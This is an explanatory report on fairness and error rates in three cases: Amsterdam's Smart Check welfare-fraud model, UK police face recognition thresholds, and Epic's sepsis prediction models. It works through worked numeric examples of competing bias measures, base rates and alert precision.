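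Amsterdam officials knew how much harm screening for welfare fraud could do. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that shows how each input affects the result. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postal codes that can stand in for ethnicity. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected. One employee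 checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to identify which characteristics were associated with applications that staff had labeled "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation.

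### Four definitions of fairness

To test the model for bias, the city had to define equal treatment. Four common definitions each require a different rate to be equal across groups. In the formulas below, an "incorrect" application is one that deserves investigation.

| Definition | Rate that must be equal | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | Does the model flag each group equally often? |
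| Equal true positive rates | incorrect and flagged ÷ all incorrect | Does it catch the same share of incorrect applications? |
| Equal false positive rates | correct and flagged ÷ all correct | Do people with correct applications run the same risk of a flag? |
| Equal precision | incorrect and flagged ÷ all flagged | Is a flag equally likely to be right? |

The impact ratio is a test of demographic parity. All four definitions sound reasonable, but they conflict when the base rate of incorrect applications differs between groups. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% in both of these groups:

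| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect | 100 | 50 |
| Incorrect and flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Correct and flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 150 | 125 |
| Precision | 40% | 24% |

The model meets the second and third definitions exactly. But it flags more people in group A, which violates demographic parity, and its flags are wrong more often in group B, which violates equal precision.

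Fixing one of these problems creates another. If the model still caught 30 incorrect applications in group B but wrongly flagged only 45 people there, precision would be 40% in both groups. The false positive rate in group B would then be 45 ÷ 950, or 4.7%, so people with correct applications would be more than twice as likely to be investigated if they were in group A. If the model instead flagged 150 people in each group, precision in group B could not exceed 33%, because only 50 applications there are incorrect.

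Two papers showed that this conflict is general: *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), by Chouldechova. Chouldechova's result follows from the definitions. With *b* for the base rate:

false positive rate = true positive rate × (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision)

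If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision, only the base rate can differ on the right-hand side, and when it does, the false positive rates must differ too. The main exception is a model that never flags a correct application, because its precision is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues studied risk scores instead of yes-or-no flags, and found that their fairness conditions could all hold only if base rates were equal or prediction was perfect.

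When base rates differ, demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of each group, also conflicts with equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. A model can meet both requirements only if it flags correct and incorrect applications at the same rate, which makes it no better than random selection.

The theorems rule out full equality on every measure, but a model that made fewer mistakes about both groups could still narrow several gaps at once. The theorems therefore do not support Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

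### The measure the city chose

Amsterdam chose a fifth measure, the false positive share:

false positive share = correct and flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The city started from the harm that an unwarranted investigation does to an applicant. Equal false positive shares would spread that burden evenly across groups. Officials rejected equal precision because they thought it focused on the model's efficiency instead of its effects on vulnerable people.

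The measure is also more practical, because the city could calculate it by investigating only the flagged applications and counting everyone in each group. To calculate a true or false positive rate, the city would also need to know which unflagged applications were incorrect.

The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, and in the example above they are close: the shares are 9.0% and 9.5%, and both rates are 10%. They diverge when many applications are incorrect, as in the data that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of Smart Check:

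| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model was about 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one by the city's measure, and 70% more likely by the false positive rate. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in this data deserved investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. The false positive rate is more relevant to a non-Dutch applicant who filled in the form correctly and wants to know the risk of being investigated.

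Judged by precision, the model appears to treat Dutch applicants worse instead, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Someone defending the model's treatment of migrants could have cited that figure accurately.

### Reweighting the training data

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the inputs did not prevent this, probably because other inputs were correlated with them.

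The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others in training. It gave cases that had deserved investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation.

For example, suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, against 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases as 1.25, the weighted total is 50 investigation-worthy cases and 50 others. Swapping the two weights for the Western cases gives the same totals. The model is then less likely to learn to associate non-Western nationality, or anything correlated with it, with errors.

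In the city's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. The model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports discovered the gap for parents. The city had not checked for it because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

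Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. The city could test more subgroups, but each would contain fewer people, and correcting the model for one could make it worse for another.

A researcher who studied fairness methods at the city in 2020 had already concluded that they do not always work as promised, according to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* from CBS, the Dutch statistics office. The study found that the trade-off between fairness and predictive power depended mainly on the quality of the original data.

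### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, but the register entry dates it to April through July.

The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

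The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on data where such cases are common tends to overpredict them where they are rarer. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

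Chance may have contributed to the 22% gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, a relative difference of 22%. If the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 16% of the time. If the shares were 24.4% and 20%, the relative difference would still be 22%, but a gap at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time. Like an impact ratio, the 22% figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

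The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results. The Pulitzer Center article instead describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the mix of applicants may have changed between the two periods, and the city had no comparison group to show how caseworkers would have handled the same people.

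Members of the project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

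In its public register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, the city lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at selecting applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims come from the tests before the pilot, and the entry contains no results from the pilot.

### Outcomes known only for people investigated

The city knew whether an application was incorrect only if someone had investigated it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, so those cases may not resemble the rest.

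Selective labels can mislead a model about which group is riskier. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom made errors. Caseworkers investigate 100 people in the first group on weak suspicions and find 20 errors. In the second group, they investigate only 40 people, all on strong suspicions, and also find 20 errors. The recorded error rate is 20% in the first group and 50% in the second, although the true rate is 5% in both. Because caseworkers were more lenient toward the second group, a model trained on these records could learn that this group is riskier.

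Amsterdam found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, whereas the first version of the model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often. Selective labels may have caused this difference, as in the example, but the pattern does not prove that they did.

The same problem affects tests of the finished model. If nobody investigates the applications it does not flag, errors in them go unnoticed and its true positive rate looks too high. In its analysis, Lighthouse Reports counted an unflagged application as correctly unflagged if caseworkers also saw no need to investigate it, but they could have missed the same errors as the model.

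Even when a case is investigated, its label depends on human judgment. An investigator who is too quick to find fault with migrants will record some of the model's false positives as correct flags. The bias test would then make the model's treatment of migrants look fairer than it was.

### The objections of welfare clients

The city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer inputs in the algorithm and to drop age. In March 2022 the council also told the city to discontinue the experiment. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a city-run collection, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but does not mention that the council told the city to stop.

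The council objected that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent. With the error rates from the earlier example, a model that screened 1,000 such applications would catch 18 of the 30 fraudulent ones and wrongly flag 97 others, so about 84% of the applicants it flagged would not have committed fraud. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so more of its flags would have been useful than in this calculation, but investigating someone over a mistake on a form is harder to justify than investigating fraud.

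Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have approved, and thought the group had "too much emotion" in it. But the council's main objection did not depend on how well the model performed. A bias test can measure whether a city distributes wrongful investigations evenly, but it cannot determine whether the city should use people's data to decide whom to suspect. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

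Amsterdam's testing also put applicants at risk of discrimination, because the city discovered the new biases by running the model on people whose applications were at stake. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts points out that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. A city could reduce this risk by running a model alongside caseworkers without acting on its flags, as Amsterdam did in its earlier test.

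### Whether caseworkers were fairer

When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, whose selections its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this hard to accept, because returning to the old process was also a decision. The city's executive had agreed with its auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and added that well-designed algorithms could reduce bias. It wrote this in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter sent a month before the pilot's cancellation was announced.

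In the pilot, Smart Check wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, just as caseworkers had done. Removing the model therefore did not remove the discrimination, and bias alone was a weak reason to prefer the caseworkers. The better reason was that the model increased the number of investigations without being much better at choosing which cases to investigate.

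The city learned about its caseworkers' bias because it needed a baseline for the model. Its routine measures had not revealed the bias. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, gives a satisfaction score of 8.0 out of 10 for the handling of new welfare applications in 2023, but most rejected applicants gave a failing mark. The city planned to also measure whether welfare clients felt properly treated, but acknowledged that this would not reveal discrimination.

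Complaints were little help either. The city received 301 complaints about how staff had treated people between 2021 and 2023, but did not sort them by type. Since 2020, it had recorded only four whose descriptions contained the word "discrimination". Applicants may notice rudeness, but they cannot see whether a caseworker refers women for investigation more often than men.

The council had asked how the city prevented bias in handling applications. An earlier draft by Gemeente Amsterdam contains a note suggesting that the answer cite the analysis from the Smart Check pilot, but the later draft does not cite it. MIT Technology Review and its partners reported that the city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and postponed it several times.

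In the later draft, the city proposed a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Because random selection does not depend on a caseworker's judgment or a model's score, it would show more accurately how common errors are in each group and how many the usual process misses. But if only 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases, too few to compare groups precisely. The city would also have to investigate hundreds of people it had no reason to suspect, imposing the burden that Smart Check was meant to reduce.

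## Police face recognition in the United Kingdom: error rates and thresholds

In 2024, British police chiefs raised the threshold of a face-recognition system to reduce its bias. They reversed the decision the next month because searches were producing fewer leads. Lighthouse Reports thought that Amsterdam could also have raised the threshold of its welfare model, to stop it from flagging too many people.

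### Live recognition and retrospective search

In live face recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, a set of photos of people the police want to find. A close match triggers an alert, and officers decide whether to stop the person. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live face recognition, according to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology research.

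In retrospective search, police compare a photo of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a phone, with photos in the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million custody photos, and police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system. In operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone with a phone and searches for the face immediately.

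The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. In live recognition, a score above the threshold raises an alert. A retrospective search lists the most similar photos, and a threshold removes those that score too low. Each product has its own scale, so a score of 0.6 from one cannot be compared with 0.6 from another.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested several of these systems. It reports two rates:

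true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database

false positive identification rate = searches that return anyone above the threshold ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

In live recognition, each person who walks past the camera counts as one search, and the watchlist is the database. The false positive rate rises with the size of the database, because each extra photo could resemble the person by coincidence. While the rate is small, the laboratory assumes that ten times as many photos produce ten times as many false matches.

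### The 2023 test of live recognition

Police cannot measure the true positive rate from ordinary operations, because they never learn which wanted people walked past unnoticed. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured it by sending known people into the crowd. In the summer of 2022, 405 people, mostly hired extras, walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff. Mansfield's laboratory later ran the video through NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. The test watchlist contained photos of the participants and about 178,000 custody photos, balanced by sex and across Asian, Black and white people.

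At the default threshold of 0.60, NeoFace recognized participants on 89% of their passes. When the laboratory took their photos off the watchlist, it matched them to someone else on 0.30% of passes, or 12 of about 4,000. Because police watchlists were much shorter than the one in the test, Mansfield scaled the result down to a watchlist of 10,000 photos, which gave a false positive rate of 0.017%, or about one in 6,000.

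Street conditions affected the results as much as who the participants were. On the busiest day, the system recognized people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of passes and taller people on 91%, probably because the crowd hid shorter people from the camera. A test on a fixed set of photos would not have shown this effect.

The differences between ethnic groups depended on the threshold. At 0.56, the system falsely matched 33 participants, 22 of them Black, although Black participants made 29% of the passes. The imbalance was also statistically significant at 0.58, but not at 0.60. At 0.64 there were no false matches. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible.

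Error rates may still differ between groups at 0.60. The system falsely matched only seven people at that threshold, and a significance test can miss a large difference with so few cases. None of the seven was white, although white participants made 45% of the passes. If false matches were equally likely for everyone, the chance of this would be about 1.5%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known, but the same pattern appears at lower thresholds. The stronger argument for 0.60 is that false matches become rare for everyone.

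The true positive rate was also lowest for Black women, at 83%, compared with 90% for the other groups combined. This difference narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the National Physical Laboratory's later test of a rival product on the same video. At a threshold of 55 on that product's scale, the true positive rate was again 89%, and the estimated false positive rate was 0.017% with a watchlist of 18,000. Differences in false positive rates between groups were statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55 and above.

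The result also depended on the length of the watchlist. At a threshold of 50, Black women had the highest estimated false positive rate of any group, at 0.27% with 18,000 photos on the watchlist and 0.027% with 1,800. National police guidance suggests staying below 0.1% in most operations, so the laboratory judged the system equitable only with the shorter watchlist.

### What the rates mean in a crowd

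Suppose 100,000 people walk past cameras that perform as well as NeoFace did at a threshold of 0.60, and 20 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. The system will pick out 20 × 89%, or about 18, of those 20. It will also raise false alerts for 99,980 × 0.017%, or about 17 people. Almost half of the alerts are wrong because so few people in the crowd are on the watchlist.

Lowering the threshold to 0.56 raises the two rates to 94% and 0.065%. The police would find about one more wanted person, but false alerts would rise to 65. At 0.62, the rates are 82% and less than 0.004%, so the police would find about 16 wanted people with no more than four false alerts. Compared with 0.56, the police would miss two or three more wanted people but avoid at least 60 false alerts. Mansfield measured the rates at 0.56 and 0.62 with slightly stricter settings for detecting faces.

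### The test of retrospective search

In December 2025, the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It covers the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory reused photos of participants from the 2022 study. It ran 3,513 searches for people who had another photo in a database of about 180,000, and 3,914 for people who did not.

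| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

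The columns for each group give false positive rates. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, and most of the errors involved Black women. Overall, the rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

The ratio of Black to white false positive rates is a poor guide to which threshold is fairer. It falls from more than 100 at a threshold of 0.80 to about four at 0.70, but at 0.70 half of the searches for Black people who were not in the database wrongly returned a match. The ratio at 0.80 is also imprecise. The white rate seems to come from a single participant, since its standard error is as large as the rate. The gap between the groups is still far too large to be due to chance.

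At a threshold of 0.85, differences in the false positive rate were not statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false positives but, as in Amsterdam, removing one disparity created another. The true positive rate was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

A false match directly harms the person in the database whom the system wrongly suggests, rather than the unknown person in the suspect's photo. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory estimated the sex and ethnicity of those wrongly suggested if the people police searched for were the same mix as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory used. White men would make up 29% of the wrong top matches and account for 69% of the arrests.

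The police and the Home Office have refused to say which threshold they use. But the Home Office's *Summary* states that, at the operational setting, a search finds the right person more than 99% of the time if that person is in the database. Of the thresholds in the table, only 0.80 and below reach 99%, though the software would also reach it with no threshold. If police use 0.80, the test suggests that about one search in ten for a Black woman who is not in the database would return someone else.

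The true figure is probably higher, because the real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test. The laboratory's rule for scaling false positive rates works only for small rates, so it cannot show how much higher the true figure is.

### Why police chiefs lowered the threshold again

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, that the system made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%.

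Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. It acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but objected to the "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The fall from 56% to 14% is in yield, the share of searches that return anyone, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. In the laboratory's test, at a threshold of 0.70, a third of searches for people who were not in the database returned someone. A force could therefore have a high yield even if the database contained none of the people it was looking for.

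When the police raised the threshold, 42 of every 100 searches stopped producing a potential match. If most of those matches had been wrong, the police lost little. This is plausible, because raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 in the laboratory's tests removed more than 90% of false matches and less than 2% of true ones. But the test photos were generally good, while CCTV photos may be dark or blurred, which could give even the right person a low score. In that case, the higher threshold might have removed many real leads.

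The police could have checked how many correct matches the new, higher threshold would miss by counting the matches from earlier searches that investigators had later confirmed but that scored below it. Wilding and Boffey report no such count. The council had measured the bias, but its evidence for the benefits of the lower threshold was a number that also rises with false matches. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if police accept its racial and gender biases.

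### What arrest figures show

The police case for face recognition relies heavily on arrests. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. Finding people wanted for serious crimes is a real benefit. The fall in crime is harder to attribute to the cameras because the government gives no figures for similar areas without them.

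Arrests do not measure how accurate face recognition is. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching legal restrictions. The system may have identified all 86 correctly, although only 8% of the stops led to an arrest. The number of arrests also depends on who is on the watchlist. A force that adds people wanted for minor offenses will probably make more arrests, even if its software is no more accurate.

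A wrong match can cause harm without leading to an arrest. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police. He says police detained him for 30 minutes after cameras wrongly identified him. Police did not arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include his case.

Police also count searches and faces scanned, which are usage metrics. For example, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that the Metropolitan Police searched the national database 31,078 times in 2023–24 and South Wales Police 1,727 times.

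Counts of faces scanned are more useful alongside the numbers of alerts and false alerts, because readers can then work out what share of alerts were right and how often the cameras wrongly flagged a passer-by. These figures omit wanted people whom the cameras missed, so they cannot replace a test with known participants.

Police in South Wales have reported no wrongful arrests and no false alerts for several years, according to Computer Weekly. This is plausible, because Mansfield estimated only one false alert per 60,000 faces for a watchlist of 1,000, a typical size for the force. How impressive the record is depends on how many faces the police scanned, because at that rate having no false alerts would be unremarkable after 20,000 faces but not after a million.

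### Whether human checks catch the errors

The Home Office says the software makes no decisions. In a retrospective search, a trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match. The police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for supporting evidence before they act on it.

The laboratory tested only the software, so its false positive rates overstate how often police pursue the wrong person. The test does not show by how much, because it did not measure how many false matches human reviewers catch. Reviewers may find false matches hard to spot, since the software picks out the faces that look most like the one police are searching for. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but the number of people they had questioned because of a false match is unknown.

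The police inspectorate examined these safeguards at the Home Office's request and published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarizes the Guardian's coverage of them. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users searched with photos that were blurred or contained several faces. The human checks therefore do not always work as the Home Office describes, though these findings do not show how often they fail.

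### Whom the police choose to scan

Police can use a face recognition system far more often on one group than on another, even if it is equally accurate for both. In 2025, ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people whom South Wales officers scanned with their phones, but about 7% of the area's population and 11% of people arrested there. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained these figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The force acknowledged concerns about disproportionality and is reviewing its approach.

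The sample was small (271 scans), and neither comparison shows how many people in each group gave officers a good reason to scan them. But the laboratory's accuracy test could not have revealed the disparity. When Mansfield tested phone scans, the system ranked the right person first in every search, for every group.

Where police use cameras also affects who is falsely flagged. If they use live recognition ten times as often in one district as in an otherwise similar one, residents of the first will be falsely flagged about ten times as often, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

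Big Brother Watch also objects that live recognition cameras check everyone who passes, which greater accuracy would not change. Responding to the laboratory's first test, the group called live recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance" (Big Brother Watch, 2023). Amsterdam's Participation Council had objected to Smart Check on similar grounds.

### How the government and its watchdogs responded

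The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned about the bias in the national system only in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members oversee local forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

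The ICO also audited five forces. Essex Police had already paused live recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that the auditors found inconsistent compliance with data protection law, with better compliance for live recognition than for retrospective search. They made 107 recommendations, including checking the systems' accuracy and reducing the risk of bias. The forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

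In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights cited the scanning of faces in public without consent as one example of AI's effects on human rights (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The committee called for an AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

In November 2026, the Home Office announced plans for a law specific to policing. Under the plans, police could use face recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present, and independent testers would have to check law enforcement technologies for bias. If a force broke the rules, a new watchdog could ask a court to stop it from using a technology.

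The Home Office also plans to make new software for retrospective search available to forces from 2027, and describes it as proven to be "without bias". Its earlier *Summary* made a narrower claim, that the new software can be used at settings with no significant differences between groups. The current software also has such a setting for false positives, and police chiefs abandoned a higher threshold even though they knew it reduced the bias. Mandatory testing alone would not stop them from doing this again. The government plans to write a legal code of practice with the watchdog, and the code could require forces to publish their thresholds and show how many correct matches they gain by lowering them.

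## Sepsis alerts and medical chatbots: test accuracy and results in practice

Hospitals that use software to predict sepsis have to choose a threshold for alerts, as the police do for face recognition matches. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in US hospitals had it. Prompt treatment saves lives, so staff want an alert for every case. But if most alerts are false, staff may learn to ignore them.

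More than half of US hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it before outsiders had tested it properly.

### The first version and the area under the curve

Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers in Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

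The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots a model's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, if three patients with sepsis score 8, 5 and 3, and four without it score 6, 4, 2 and 1, there are 12 ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without it. The patient with sepsis scores higher in 9 of those pairs, so the area is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

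An area of 0.63 does not mean that 63% of alerts are right. The area describes how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold or the base rate. That makes it convenient for comparing models, but a hospital has to pick one threshold and deal with the alerts that result. At the threshold the Michigan researchers examined, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
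| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis. Its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged, and only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 38 patients for each one whose care an alert could most clearly have improved.

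Epic's figure was higher partly because the company defined sepsis differently. It identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that this trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would recognize and when, although clinicians miss some cases. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team left out scores from after clinicians had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think the company had miscalculated.

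Later tests of the first version scored from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). One study that got 0.83 identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, much as Epic had. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

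### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can tune on their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

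| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version is clearly better. When the researchers ran the old version silently on the same patients, its area under the curve was 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision was 7% to 14%. Epic's own tests of the new version gave an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time agrees with what outsiders found.

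MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but its alerts were less precise than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital choosing a model by area under the curve alone would not know how many false alarms to expect. It also could not safely copy another hospital's threshold, because a threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

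Accounting for the last row of the table lowers the true positive rate. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if the results of a standard blood count are not yet available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without those results. In Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught about 42% of all cases.

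Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In the table, each patient is counted once, and an alert is correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay. A nurse deciding whom to check first needs to know who will develop sepsis soon. Wong and colleagues also judged every score separately, counting an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total number of alerts, but most of those remaining would still be false.

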